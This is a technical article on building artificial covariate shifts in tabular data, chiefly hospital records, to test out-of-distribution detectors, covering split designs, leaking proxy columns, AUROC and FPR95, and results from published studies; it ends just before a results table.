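# Simulating covariate shift in tabular data to test out-of-distribution detectors

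## Covariate shift and the problem of testing a monitor

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that reach a predictive model while the relation between those inputs and the outcome stays the same. For example, a hospital may start to admit older patients, while a patient of a given age with given symptoms remains as likely to have a given illness as before. Hospitals, banks and online shops run predictive models on tables of records, and some also run monitors, programs that compare incoming records with the training records and warn when the two differ. Monitors are hard to test on real shifts because the affected records and their true outcomes are rarely known. Researchers therefore create artificial shifts by splitting one table according to the values in one or more columns, training a model on one part and using the other as the shifted data.

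### Four kinds of shift

A table has a row for each case and a column for each feature. For example, a hospital might use a model to classify patients with respiratory symptoms as having influenza, bacterial pneumonia or a common cold. Each row is then a patient, with numeric features (age, temperature), categorical features (sex, route of admission) and a label, the confirmed diagnosis. The hospital fits the model on a training set and measures its accuracy on a test set of other patients. With X for the features and Y for the label, the rows come from a joint distribution P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X), where P(X) is how often each kind of patient arrives and P(Y|X) is how often patients of that kind have each illness.

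Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. Yu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching under Covariate Shift*, credit Hidetoshi Shimodaira with formulating this assumption in 2000. Suppose that age group is the only feature, and that 10% of patients under 65 and 40% of those aged 65 or over have pneumonia. If 80% of the patients in the training table are under 65, 16% of its rows are pneumonia cases. If a care home then opens near the hospital and the two groups start arriving in equal numbers, 25% of patients have pneumonia, although the rate within each group is unchanged.

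A statistician can sometimes correct for such a change. The importance weight of an input is its frequency in the new data divided by its frequency in the training data, here 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the young and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the old. Weighting the training rows gives 0.8 × 0.625 × 10% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 40% = 25%, which is correct and requires no new diagnoses. The method needs training data wherever the new data falls, as Yu and Szepesvári point out. If the old table held no patients over 65, there would be no rows to weight for that group, and the statistician could not learn how often they have pneumonia from new patients without diagnoses.

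Conditional shift, which many papers call concept shift or concept drift, is a change in P(Y|X). For example, after a vaccination campaign against pneumonia, a 70-year-old with a given fever would be less likely to have pneumonia than before. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, also require P(X) to stay the same. This makes the definition clean, but a real event may well change both P(X) and P(Y|X).

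Label shift is a change in P(Y), the overall frequency of the outcomes. Dolin and colleagues give the flu season as an example, but they use the term more narrowly, for cases where patients with a given illness look the same as before and only the numbers with each illness change. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) is proportional to P(X|Y) · P(Y), so this kind of shift generally changes P(Y|X) too. If influenza becomes three times as common and its symptoms stay the same, a feverish patient is more likely to have influenza than before. The care home raised the share of pneumonia through covariate shift alone, so one event can be several kinds of shift at once.

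Semantic shift means that rows appear whose class was absent from the training data. If a new virus reaches the town, every answer the hospital model can give for patients who have it is wrong. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use "semantic shift" and "label shift" interchangeably, so readers of that literature should check whether "label shift" refers to new classes or new proportions. They also describe semantic shift as the main target of work on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which aims to detect inputs unlike the training data. Much of that work developed around image classification, where the model is usually expected to handle covariate shift. For example, *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for such detectors by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), notes that a blurry image of a dog still shows a dog. The same distinction applies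 to tabular data. In the online marketplace that Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe in *CCD*, a new seller listing goods in a familiar category is a covariate shift, while a listing in a category absent from the training data is a semantic shift.

A monitor that reads only the features can detect only changes in P(X). If the vaccination campaign doesn't change the mix of patients, the monitor will detect nothing, however wrong the model's predictions become. It also cannot confirm that a shift it detects is purely covariate. Dolin and colleagues write that the assumption of a fixed P(Y|X) typically can't be verified in practice without explicit testing.

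### Three monitoring jobs

The most direct way to monitor a model is to compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and this is hard to beat when outcomes arrive quickly. But a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and Dolin and colleagues report that clinical labels are often delayed, costly or missing. They also cite a review in which only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Teams without labels monitor the input features instead. The literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) points out that methods that compare data distributions need no labels, but the shifts they detect may not affect the model's performance.

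Monitoring without labels involves three tasks, which *Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation* (Bouvier, Maggio and colleagues, 2022) scores separately.

One job of a monitor is to score single rows. A row-level detector scores how much each incoming patient differs from the training data and flags those whose score passes a threshold. The hospital can then send flagged cases to a doctor instead of relying on the model.

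Another is to raise an alarm on a batch, using a statistical test to compare a whole sample of new rows, such as last month's admissions, with the training data. Bouvier and colleagues apply the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to the model's uncertainty scores. In the care home example, a row-level detector may rightly pass every 80-year-old, because the hospital has always treated some, but a batch test can detect that there are now unusually many of them.

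The remaining task is to estimate the model's error. One technique starts from the error rate on labelled test data, say 12%, and finds the level of uncertainty that 12% of those test rows exceed. If 20% of the new rows exceed the same level, the estimated error is 20%. This estimate is reliable only if uncertainty relates to error in the same way on the new data, and a shift can change that relationship. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) explains that guarantees on false alarms for monitoring without labels depend on assumptions about the model's calibration (whether its stated probabilities match observed frequencies). It proposes a method that uses a small number of true labels to correct the bias.

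A detector that ignores performance can notice a shift but cannot tell whether the shift is harmful, meaning that it lowers performance by more than a stated tolerance. Mougan and Nielsen (2022), in *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap*, give the simplest case, in which the distribution of a column of random noise changes but there is no reason to expect the model to get worse. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) finds the same problem in four real tables, on hospital readmission, bank marketing, credit default and US census records. Five standard detectors easily told shifted rows from unshifted ones, although accuracy fell by less than the study's threshold for harm, 4.84 percentage points. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) cites earlier work in which feature-drift measures correlated only weakly with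 actual performance loss.

### Why the tester must know where the shift is

To grade a monitor, the tester needs an answer key, and each job calls for a different one.

| Job | What the monitor puts out | What the tester must know | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score single rows | A number for each row | Which rows come from the shifted data | AUROC, FPR95 |
| Raise an alarm on a batch | Shift or no shift | Whether the batch really shifted | Share of correct decisions at a fixed significance level |
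| Estimate the error | A predicted accuracy or error rate | The true outcomes of the shifted rows | Average gap between predicted and true performance |

Deployment rarely provides any of these. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical imaging model that developers trained on patients from Beijing and Shanghai and now want to use in Guangzhou. The new hospitals can supply images immediately, but the diagnoses needed to check the model take longer. People want a monitor while they are waiting for those diagnoses, but without them it is hard to tell whether the monitor works.

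The simplest way to create an artificial shift is to add a constant to a column. If a tester adds 20 years to every patient's age and feeds the altered rows to the monitor, the location and size of the shift are known exactly. Mougan and Nielsen reject this method as unrepresentative, because the true outcomes might have changed if such a shift had happened in the world. In the pneumonia example, suppose the addition moves every patient into the group aged 65 or over. Real patients of that age have pneumonia 40% of the time, but the altered table keeps the old diagnoses, of which 16% are pneumonia. A model that has correctly learned the 40% rate now appears badly wrong, and an accurate estimate of its error on real patients would be judged inaccurate. Besides the intended covariate shift, the tester has created a conditional shift that exists only in the altered file. Changing age alone also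 makes the rows unrealistic, since a schoolchild's height and weight are now recorded for a 30-year-old.

Researchers can alter images more freely than tables, because anyone can see that a blurred photo of a dog still shows a dog. Yu and colleagues note that with tables it is hard to ensure the outcome stays the same when the features change.

The objection applies most strongly to tests of error estimates and of harmful shift, because these depend on the labels. It matters less when a test only checks whether a detector notices a corrupted row. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023), a benchmark on intensive-care records, multiplies one feature by 10, 100 or 1,000 and repeats this 100 times with different features. This is a fair imitation of a unit error or a misplaced decimal point, and the test does not require a correct diagnosis for a patient with a heart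 rate of 7,000. But it is weak evidence of how a detector would handle an ageing population.

Another option is to generate the whole table from equations, so that the tester sets P(X) and P(Y|X) and knows every answer. But the columns are then related only in the ways that someone thought to specify. Dividing a real table into training and test sets avoids both problems. The tester changes no values, so each row keeps its real outcome, and only the assignment of rows to the two sets is artificial. However, P(Y|X) may not be the same in both sets, since old and young patients, for example, may differ in ways that no column records.

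### One table, three sets

In the basic design, the tester splits a table in two by a rule. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 labelled patients, 8,000 of them under 65, and the rule is to split at age 65. The 8,000 younger patients become the in-distribution (ID) part, and the other 2,000 become the OOD test set. The tester draws 1,600 patients at random from the ID part as the ID test set and keeps the remaining 6,400 as the training set. The tester trains the model and the detector on the training set alone, then runs both on the two test sets.

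A flexible model fits its training rows closely, so a detector might separate them from OOD rows merely because they were used in training. An ID test set of rows held out from training rules out this explanation. It also provides the baseline for the shift gap, which is the model's performance on ID test rows minus its performance on OOD test rows.

Detectors often have settings to tune, and tuning them on the test rows inflates the measured performance. Zhang and colleagues found this practice in earlier image work and set aside separate ID and OOD validation data, with no overlap between the OOD validation and test classes. Tabular tests also need separate validation data, which is harder to arrange when a single split of the dataset yields only one OOD group.

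A detector's score depends a good deal on how far the OOD rows lie from the training data. Near-OOD rows closely resemble the training data and far-OOD rows clearly do not. Azizmalayeri and colleagues create near-OOD patients by dividing one hospital database by a feature such as age or sex, and take far-OOD patients from a different database. Zhang and colleagues separate near from far by image content for their small datasets, but for ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, they sort the OOD sets by how well detectors had done on them. Poor scores on near-OOD data are then not a finding, because those scores determined which sets were called near-OOD. There is no agreed rule for tables, and Bouvier and colleagues note that there is no standard for what counts as an OOD sample, particularly in tabular data.

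### AUROC and FPR95

Suppose a detector gives four ID test patients the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and three OOD patients the scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, where a higher score means less like the training data. There are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to pair an ID patient with an OOD patient. The OOD patient at 0.3 outscores two ID patients, the one at 0.6 outscores three, and the one at 0.8 outscores all four, so the OOD patient scores higher in 9 of the 12 pairs. This fraction, 9/12 = 0.75, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). In general, the AUROC is the probability that a random OOD row scores higher than a random ID row, with ties counted as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gets 1. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score shifted rows as more like the training data than ID rows.

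Unlike AUROC, a working monitor needs a threshold. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% detection, is the share of ID rows the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD rows. With three OOD patients, catching 95% means catching all three, so the threshold drops to 0.3. The ID patients at 0.4 and 0.7 then trigger false alarms, so FPR95 is 2/4, or 50%.

Papers disagree about which class counts as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts ID rows as positive, so it sets the threshold to accept 95% of ID rows and reports the share of OOD rows that are also accepted. For the seven patients above, this threshold accepts everyone up to 0.7, including the OOD patients at 0.3 and 0.6, which gives 67%. The first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022) also counted ID rows as positive, but version 1.5 switched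 to OOD rows a year later. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, counts OOD rows as positive but still sets its threshold using the ID data. Two published figures for "FPR@95" may therefore measure different things. AUROC avoids this problem because swapping the positive class and reversing the sign of the scores leaves it unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) show in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

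Neither measure depends on how common shifted rows are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when one group is far larger than the other. Suppose 1 in 100 of the hospital's patients is OOD and the detector has the FPR95 of 50% found above. Out of 10,000 patients, it catches 95 of the 100 OOD cases but also flags 4,950 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so fewer than 2% of the patients it flags are OOD.

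## Holding out rows by category or cutoff

The method used to split the hospital data at age 65 works for any column, with a cutoff for a numeric feature or a list of categories for a categorical one. The tester chooses which column to split on, which side to train on and whether to keep that column as an input. These choices can make a shift that no detector finds detectable with a single line of code.

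### Splits that researchers have used

Bouvier and colleagues split seven public datasets, each on one categorical column, and then deleted that column from both parts.

| Dataset | Splitting feature | OOD rows |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census records) | Gender | Women |
| Bank (marketing calls) | Job | Students |
| Default of credit card clients | Sex | Men |
| Forest Covertype | Wilderness area | One of four areas |
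| Video Games | Genre | Action games |
| Heart | Gender | The gender coded 2 |
| BNG Zoo | Domestic or not | Domestic animals |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues split two databases of intensive-care patients, eICU and MIMIC-IV. In both, one test trained on patients over 70 and treated younger ones as OOD, and another trained on women and treated men as OOD. In eICU, they also trained on Caucasian patients alone and on African American patients alone. In MIMIC-IV, they also ran separate tests that trained on patients admitted for surgery on the same day and on patients whose first ward was the cardiovascular unit. They chose only variables that stay fixed during a patient's stay because they considered these closer to real shifts in hospitals. They give the example of a model built mostly on young patients that may be unreliable for the elderly, although their own age split trains on older patients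 and tests on younger ones.

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, had used a similar design on eICU and MIMIC-III, an earlier version of MIMIC-IV. With help from medical professionals, they chose patient groups by age (newborns), ethnicity, sex, admission type and diagnosis, then removed each group from training and used it for testing. They decided against taking OOD data from an unrelated dataset with different classes, as image researchers often do, because their task was to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, where a third outcome is very unlikely.

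A holdout is an extreme shift because the held-out group has no rows in training and makes up the entire OOD set. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a study of medical images, also simulates a milder shift, in which the training data includes some images of "adequate" quality and the new batch contains only images of that quality.

### Keeping or deleting the splitting feature

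Suppose the hospital trains on patients under 65, the oldest of them 64, and tests a detector on these ten patients.

| Patient | Set | Age | Regular medicines | Temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ID | 23 | 0 | 38.9 |
| B | ID | 31 | 1 | 38.2 |
| C | ID | 38 | 0 | 39.1 |
| D | ID | 47 | 2 | 38.4 |
| E | ID | 55 | 1 | 37.9 |
| F | ID | 62 | 5 | 38.6 |
| G | OOD | 67 | 3 | 38.3 |
| H | OOD | 71 | 1 | 38.7 |
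| I | OOD | 78 | 6 | 38.0 |
| J | OOD | 84 | 8 | 39.0 |

If the tester keeps the age column, a simple rule can score each patient by the number of years above 64, the highest age in the training data. Patients A to F score 0, and G to J score 3, 7, 14 and 20. The OOD patient scores higher in all 6 × 4 = 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 1. If the training set contains only men, a rule that flags any gender absent from training also gets an AUROC of 1. The tester learns nothing about the data from these results, because the split guarantees that training and OOD values in that column never overlap.

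If the tester deletes the age column, a detector can use only the other columns, so the result depends on how closely they follow age. Scoring patients by their number of regular medicines ranks the OOD patient higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, counting ties as half, for an AUROC of 0.83. Scoring them by temperature gives 12 of 24, an AUROC of 0.5.

Keeping the splitting feature and deleting it imitate different shifts that happen in practice. When a care home opens nearby, the hospital records its patients' ages, and keeping the column tests whether a detector flags ages that were absent from its training data. But the cause of a shift is often missing from the table. If a new ambulance contract brings in patients from another district and the hospital doesn't record addresses, a detector can only pick up the change through its effects on recorded features, so deleting the splitting feature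 is the better imitation. Deleting a feature that affects the outcome can also change P(Y|X), which is a separate problem. Running both versions takes little extra work, and the difference between the two scores shows how much a detector relies on the splitting feature.

A general-purpose detector may not use the splitting column even if it is left in the data. Azizmalayeri and colleagues list age, gender, ethnicity, admission type and first care unit among the variables they used, but they do not state whether they removed the splitting feature in each test. Their detectors scored close to 0.5 on the age splits, but this is weak evidence that they deleted age, because a column that separates the two groups perfectly can still have little effect on a detector's score when there are hundreds of others.

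A detector that adds up distances over all columns can miss a shift in one of them. The eICU data has 14 measurements over time, each summarised by 6 statistics over 7 time windows, which makes 588 columns, plus 5 fixed ones such as age. One simple detector measures how many standard deviations each value lies from the training mean and sums the squares of these distances. Each column adds about 1 to an ID patient's total, which is therefore near 593. If the columns were independent and normally distributed, this total would have a standard deviation of about 34 across ID patients. An age three standard deviations from the mean adds 9 instead of 1, which raises the total by only 8. If the OOD patients were all like this, the detector's AUROC would be about 0.57, while a rule using age alone would get 1.

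If the researchers deleted the age column, the near-chance scores on the age splits may mean that the other columns contain little information about age. If they kept it, the detectors failed to use a column that completely separates the groups, which is a much worse failure. Azizmalayeri's doctoral thesis, *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (2026), reports that existing methods struggle with subtle shifts, but how subtle an age split is depends on whether the data includes the age column.

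Software can also remove the column accidentally. In a men-only training set the gender column is constant, and many data pipelines drop constant columns. Encoders that turn categories into 0/1 columns can often be set to represent an unseen category as all zeros. A tester who wants to keep the splitting feature should therefore check the detector's input.

### Columns that give the split away

Deleting the column used to split the data often leaves a proxy, another column with much of the same information. The Adult dataset has a "relationship" column with values such as "husband" and "wife". Bouvier and colleagues trained on men and deleted the gender column, but a detector could still find many of the married women because "wife" almost never appears among men.

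Bouvier and colleagues' Covertype split may leave in columns that reveal which rows are OOD. The dataset records wilderness area in four 0/1 columns, and each plot of forest has a 1 in exactly one of them. They name only the first area's column as their splitting feature. If they deleted only that column, the other three add up to 0 for every OOD row and to 1 for every ID row, so a rule that sums them gets an AUROC of 1. They publish averages over the seven datasets, so readers can't tell whether any detector's score benefited from this.

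Ulmer and colleagues avoided the most obvious leak because their inputs were only the 588 columns of measurements over time, which included none of the splitting features. To measure how much each held-out group differed from the remaining training data, they ran Welch's t-test, which checks whether two groups have different means, on each column and reported the percentage of columns with a significant difference at p < 0.01. Newborns had the highest percentage and were the only group the models could distinguish from the training data. Even the two methods that model the training data directly failed on the other groups.

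This percentage is a poor guide to how detectable a group is, because significance depends on the number of rows. If a column's mean differs between the groups by 0.05 standard deviations, the t-statistic is about 2.9 (p < 0.01) with 10,000 training rows and 5,000 OOD rows. With only 50 OOD rows it is about 0.35, far from significant. In both cases the column would give an AUROC of only 0.51, too low to flag single patients. Ulmer and colleagues explain their misses similarly, suggesting that the held-out patients are scattered among the training patients even where many of their features differ significantly.

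A more direct check is to train an ordinary classifier to tell ID rows from OOD rows using the remaining columns, then measure its AUROC on rows it was not trained on. Unlike a real detector, this classifier learns from labelled OOD rows. If it reaches only 0.55, the columns probably contain little information about the split, and a detector that scores 0.52 has not missed much. If it reaches 0.99, the same detector has missed almost everything.

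Models can perform worse on a held-out group even when that group is hard to detect as OOD. When Ulmer and colleagues held out emergency admissions in MIMIC-III, their models did little better than chance at detecting these patients as OOD. The models' AUROC for predicting death was 0.71 to 0.74 in this group, compared with about 0.85 for most models on the general test set.

### Using patients that a study excluded

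Holding out a group means removing its rows from training and fitting a new detector for each group. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, point out that medical datasets often already have OOD rows, because researchers set inclusion and exclusion criteria before they build a model, and the patients they exclude can serve as the OOD set. One detector trained on the eligible patients can then score every excluded group. If the excluded data has too few patients, Zadorozhny and colleagues advise withholding a group from training instead.

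They describe three sources of OOD groups: static criteria such as age or race, dynamic criteria such as a treatment that a patient may start or stop, and diseases that are new or rare in the training data.

They tried this on intensive-care records from Amsterdam University Medical Centers, collected between 2003 and 2016, with one row per patient per day. The task was to predict whether a patient leaving intensive care would die or be readmitted within seven days. They compared six detectors that learn what the training data looks like, including an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder, probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA) and a normalising flow. An autoencoder is a network that compresses and reconstructs each row and gives a high score to rows it reconstructs badly. A variational autoencoder is its probabilistic version. PPCA is a linear method that describes the data with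 a few underlying factors. A normalising flow is a network that transforms the data into a normal distribution to estimate how probable each row is.

| OOD group | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients on earlier days of their stay | Fewer at longer distances from discharge | AUROC rose with distance for five of six detectors; the flow was near 1 at 4–5 days |
| Moved to intensive or critical care elsewhere | 245 | Most detectors found these harder than deaths |
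| Moved to another hospital | 456 | Most detectors found these harder than deaths |
| Died in intensive care | 10 | Most detectors found these easier than transfers |
| On a ventilator | 15,374 | Most detectors gave higher scores; the flow separated them best |
| On continuous blood filtration | 1,610 | Most detectors gave higher scores; the flow separated them best |
| On norepinephrine or enoximone (heart and blood-pressure drugs) | 774 and 57 | Flow AUROC up to 0.97–0.98 |
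| Confirmed COVID-19 | 130 | Above 0.70 for the autoencoders and PPCA; above 0.90 for the flow |
| Suspected COVID-19 | 140 | Above 0.90 for the flow |

Zadorozhny and colleagues conclude that the flow and the variational autoencoder performed consistently well. Their results are much better than those of Ulmer and colleagues, probably in part because they chose different groups. All the groups in the table come from rows outside the eligible data. Zadorozhny and colleagues recommend withholding groups and testing on demographic criteria, but they report no results for either. Excluded patients also tend to differ from eligible ones in obvious ways, since that is why the study excluded them. Both teams tested an autoencoder and PPCA, which failed on nearly all of the withheld groups in Ulmer and colleagues' study but exceeded 0.70 on COVID-19 patients in Amsterdam. The hospitals and columns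 also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Zadorozhny and colleagues note that in the ventilator test, no column directly records whether a patient is on a ventilator, so a detector has to infer it from proxies. The inputs include the oxygen concentration a patient breathes, the oxygen flow and the volume of each breath, which ventilators control or measure. They also include creatinine and urea, which blood filtration removes. The test is fair because a hospital's monitor would have these columns too, but it gives little evidence of how well a detector would find groups that lack such proxies.

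In the COVID-19 test, a detector may have reacted to changes in treatment or record-keeping as well as to the disease. The pandemic began years after the last of the Amsterdam training data was recorded, and the COVID-19 records came from a separate collection project.

Excluded groups mostly test whether a detector can catch a model being used on the wrong patients. Zadorozhny and colleagues train the prediction model on each patient's last day in intensive care, because doctors would use it when considering discharge. A patient on a ventilator is usually far from that point. Testing the detector on such patients is a useful safety check, but it doesn't imitate a gradual change in who arrives at the hospital. Excluded patients may also lack a valid outcome. Someone who died in intensive care cannot be readmitted, so the tester can score the detector on that group but cannot calculate a shift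 gap. Withholding a group of eligible patients avoids this problem because their outcomes are still valid.

Zadorozhny and colleagues also propose a test for which the splitting feature has to stay in the data. The tester splits on one feature, such as heart rate, trains the detector on the ID part and scores the OOD rows. SHAP, a method that divides a model's output for one row among the input features, then shows how much each feature contributed to the score. A detector does well if the splitting feature accounts for a large share. Because the test measures which features led the detector to flag a row, it is still useful when the AUROC is perfect. Correlated features can make the results misleading, since SHAP may divide the contribution among them. In the ten-patient table, a detector that flagged the right people through their medicines would do worse on this test because it used a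 different column from the one that defined the split. Explaining one patient's score took about 1.8 seconds of computing time for the autoencoder and PPCA, and between 24 and 68 seconds for the other four detectors.

### Group sizes and the choice of training side

Only ten patients in the Amsterdam tests died in intensive care, four with an autopsy and six without, and the researchers scored the two groups separately. The flow did badly on the four with an autopsy, and Zadorozhny and colleagues suggest that the many categorical columns in that version of the data caused this. Chance is an equally good explanation. If a detector scores at random, its AUROC on n OOD rows and a much larger ID test set has a standard deviation of about 1/√(12n). For four patients this is 0.14, so values from about 0.2 to 0.8 are consistent with chance. For the 774 patients on norepinephrine it is 0.01. Averaging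 over five training runs, as Zadorozhny and colleagues did, doesn't reduce the sampling error for the autopsy group, because every run uses the same four patients.

When a tester splits on whatever categories a dataset has, the held-out group can also range from about 2% of the rows (students in Bank) to about a third (women in Adult). An average over datasets gives both splits the same weight, although holding out a third of the rows shrinks the training set much more. To separate the effect of a smaller training set from that of the shift, a tester can train a second detector on a random sample of the whole table that is the same size as the reduced training set.

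Which side of the split the detector trains on can matter even more than size. Suppose a lab value is normally distributed with the same mean in two groups, but its standard deviation is twice as large among emergency patients as among patients with planned admissions. A detector scores each patient by the distance from the mean. If it trains on planned admissions, emergency patients lie further out on average, and the AUROC is 0.70. If it trains on emergency patients, planned admissions lie closer to the mean, and the AUROC falls to 0.30. A tester with enough rows should run the split in both directions, or choose the direction that matches the expected shift.

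### Holding out on two features at once

Ulmer and colleagues observe that a change in a patient population often involves more than one feature and tends to appear as a new combination of features. A tester can imitate this by splitting on two columns, for example by training on men under 65 and using women aged 65 or over as OOD. If the tester keeps both columns, a detector that reacts only to sex gets an AUROC of 1, and so does one that reacts only to age, so the score can't show which feature the detector used. Testing separately on men aged 65 or over and on women under 65 can show this. The detector that reacts only to sex gets 0.5 on the older men and 1 on the younger women.

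Wu and colleagues found the same confusion in tests with new classes and new entities, such as listings in unseen categories and listings by new sellers. If the ID test rows come from sellers in the training data and the OOD rows come from new sellers, a detector that merely reacts to unfamiliar sellers appears to recognise unseen categories. The opposite imbalance occurred in six tasks from an existing benchmark, where 62% to 92% of the OOD rows came from entities in the training data. Wu and colleagues therefore take both the ID and the OOD test rows from new entities or from a later period. They pair each trial with a random-split trial of the same size that uses the same OOD rows, so any difference in score comes from the ID rows alone.

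Splitting on two features can also make it easier to keep the splitting features in the data. For example, the tester can train on equal numbers of women under 65 and men aged 65 or over, and use equal numbers of men under 65 and women aged 65 or over as OOD data. Half of the patients in each set are then women, and half are 65 or over. If age is recorded only as those two groups, any score based on one of the columns gives an AUROC of 0.5, and so does any sum of an age score and a sex score. A detector that uses only these two columns can therefore do better than chance only by detecting the unfamiliar combination of age and sex.

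## Sorting on a numeric feature and holding out a segment

After sorting patients by a numeric feature such as age, a tester can hold out the highest values, the lowest values, both ends or a range in the middle. Researchers have used two such splits to test regression models, which predict quantities such as length of stay. The gap split trains on both ends and holds out the middle third, and the thirds split does the reverse. Both exclude the held-out range from training entirely, whereas biased sampling leaves some overlap.

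### The procedure on twelve patients

1. Choose a numeric feature and sort the rows by it.
2. Cut the sorted list into segments with equal numbers of rows, usually three.
3. Assign each segment to the training part or to the OOD test set.
4. Set aside a random sample of the training part as ID test rows.
5. Train the model and the detector, and score both on the two test sets.
6. Repeat with the next feature.

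Suppose the hospital wants to predict how long patients will stay. Twelve patients are too few to set aside ID test rows, but enough to show the cuts.

| Patient | Age | Stay (days) | Gap split | Thirds split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 2 | Train | OOD |
| 2 | 27 | 2 | Train | OOD |
| 3 | 33 | 3 | Train | OOD |
| 4 | 38 | 3 | Train | OOD |
| 5 | 45 | 3 | OOD | Train |
| 6 | 51 | 4 | OOD | Train |
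| 7 | 56 | 4 | OOD | Train |
| 8 | 60 | 5 | OOD | Train |
| 9 | 66 | 6 | Train | OOD |
| 10 | 71 | 8 | Train | OOD |
| 11 | 78 | 10 | Train | OOD |
| 12 | 85 | 13 | Train | OOD |

A simple model predicts that each patient will stay as long as the training patient closest in age. Under the gap split, it predicts 3, 3, 6 and 6 days for patients 5 to 8, with an average error of 1 day. Under the thirds split, it predicts 3 days for everyone under 45, with an average error of half a day, and 5 days for everyone over 60. Its errors for the four oldest patients are 1, 3, 5 and 8 days.

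Foong, Li and colleagues proposed the gap split in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019). They make one split for each input, so a table with eight inputs yields eight training sets and eight test sets. They keep 10% of the training rows for validation. For their in-distribution baseline, they use the benchmark's usual random splits, not rows held out from the two ends of the sorted feature.

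Mougan and Nielsen introduced the thirds split as an alternative to shifting a column by hand. They sort on each feature of eight tables in turn, fit a regression model to the middle third and evaluate it on the whole table. A window of fifty rows moves along the data, so they can compare a monitor's output with the model's true error in each third. As they describe the design, the model trains on every row of the middle third, which leaves no in-distribution test rows. Some of the apparent deterioration at the edges may therefore come from the model's close fit to its training rows. Holding back a tenth of the middle third for testing would fix this.

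Both splits assume that the feature has enough distinct values to cut. Building height in the energy table, one of the nine tables that Foong and colleagues used, takes only two values, each in half of the 768 rows. Sorting on height and removing the middle 256 rows takes out 128 buildings of each height and leaves 256 of each, so both heights remain in training. The choice of test buildings then depends on how the software breaks ties. A tester can catch this by checking whether any held-out values also appear in training, and can either move the cuts to the nearest change of value or skip the feature.

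### Interpolation and extrapolation

A model tested in a gap has training rows on both sides, so it interpolates. If the outcome changes smoothly with age, the stays of patients aged 38 and 66 limit the error of a sensible prediction for a 51-year-old. A model tested beyond the edge of its data extrapolates, and its predictions depend on the type of model. A decision tree repeats its last value, while a linear model continues its line, and nothing in the training data shows which is right.

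If a feature follows a normal distribution, rows held out from the middle third are also closer to the training data than rows held out from an outer third. The middle third covers only 0.43 standard deviations on each side of the mean, so rows in that gap lie on average 0.22 standard deviations from the nearest edge of the training range, compared with 0.66 for rows in an outer third. If the tester removes only the middle tenth, the average distance falls to 0.06. The width of the gap therefore controls how near the OOD rows are to the training data, and a tester can report a detector's score at several widths instead of one.

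The two splits can reverse the ranking of detectors. Under the gap split, the mean age of the eight training patients is 52.5. The four OOD patients are all within 7.5 years of that mean, while every training patient is at least 13.5 years from it. A detector that scores patients by their distance from the mean age would therefore rate the OOD patients as the most typical, giving an AUROC near 0. A check that flags ages outside the training range would flag nobody. Both methods work well under the thirds split, where the range check flags all eight OOD patients and the mean-distance detector scores each of them higher than any training patient.

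A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training row can detect both kinds of OOD patient, at least when age is the only column and the training set is large. With many columns, as in the intensive-care data with 593, an age missing from the training set may add little to the distance.

These splits also imitate different events. A gap arises when a model trained on data from a children's hospital and a geriatric clinic is used in a general hospital. Extrapolation arises when the population ages or when inflation pushes prices above anything in the training table. A tester who expects extrapolation learns little from a gap split. A gap split uses two thirds of the table for training and a thirds split uses one third, so some of any difference in error between them comes from the amount of training data.

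"Interpolation" describes only the column that the tester sorted on. A 51-year-old with a rare combination of test results may lie far outside the training data even though 51 falls between the training ages. Foong and colleagues refer to extrapolation when they discuss the tables on which their gap splits caused the worst failures.

### What the gap splits showed in 2019

Foong and colleagues asked whether Bayesian neural networks become uncertain in gaps in their data. An ordinary network learns one value for each weight, while a Bayesian network keeps a probability distribution over the weights. Its prediction is uncertain where plausible weights give different outputs. The exact distribution is impractical to compute, so researchers approximate it, and the approximation can lose this uncertainty.

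The study compared four approximations with an ordinary network.

- Mean-field variational inference (MFVI) treats every weight as independent of the others.
- Full-covariance variational inference (FCVI) allows weights to depend on one another.
- The sampled Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the best weights and draws weights from it to make predictions.
- The linearised Laplace approximation uses the same normal distribution but replaces the network with a linear approximation around the best weights.

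The score was the average log-likelihood of the test outcomes, which rises when the model gives a higher probability density to the true values and falls sharply when the model is confident and wrong. The table shows the results for networks with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units on the two datasets where the methods' results diverged, which cover the energy efficiency of buildings and the condition of naval propulsion plants.

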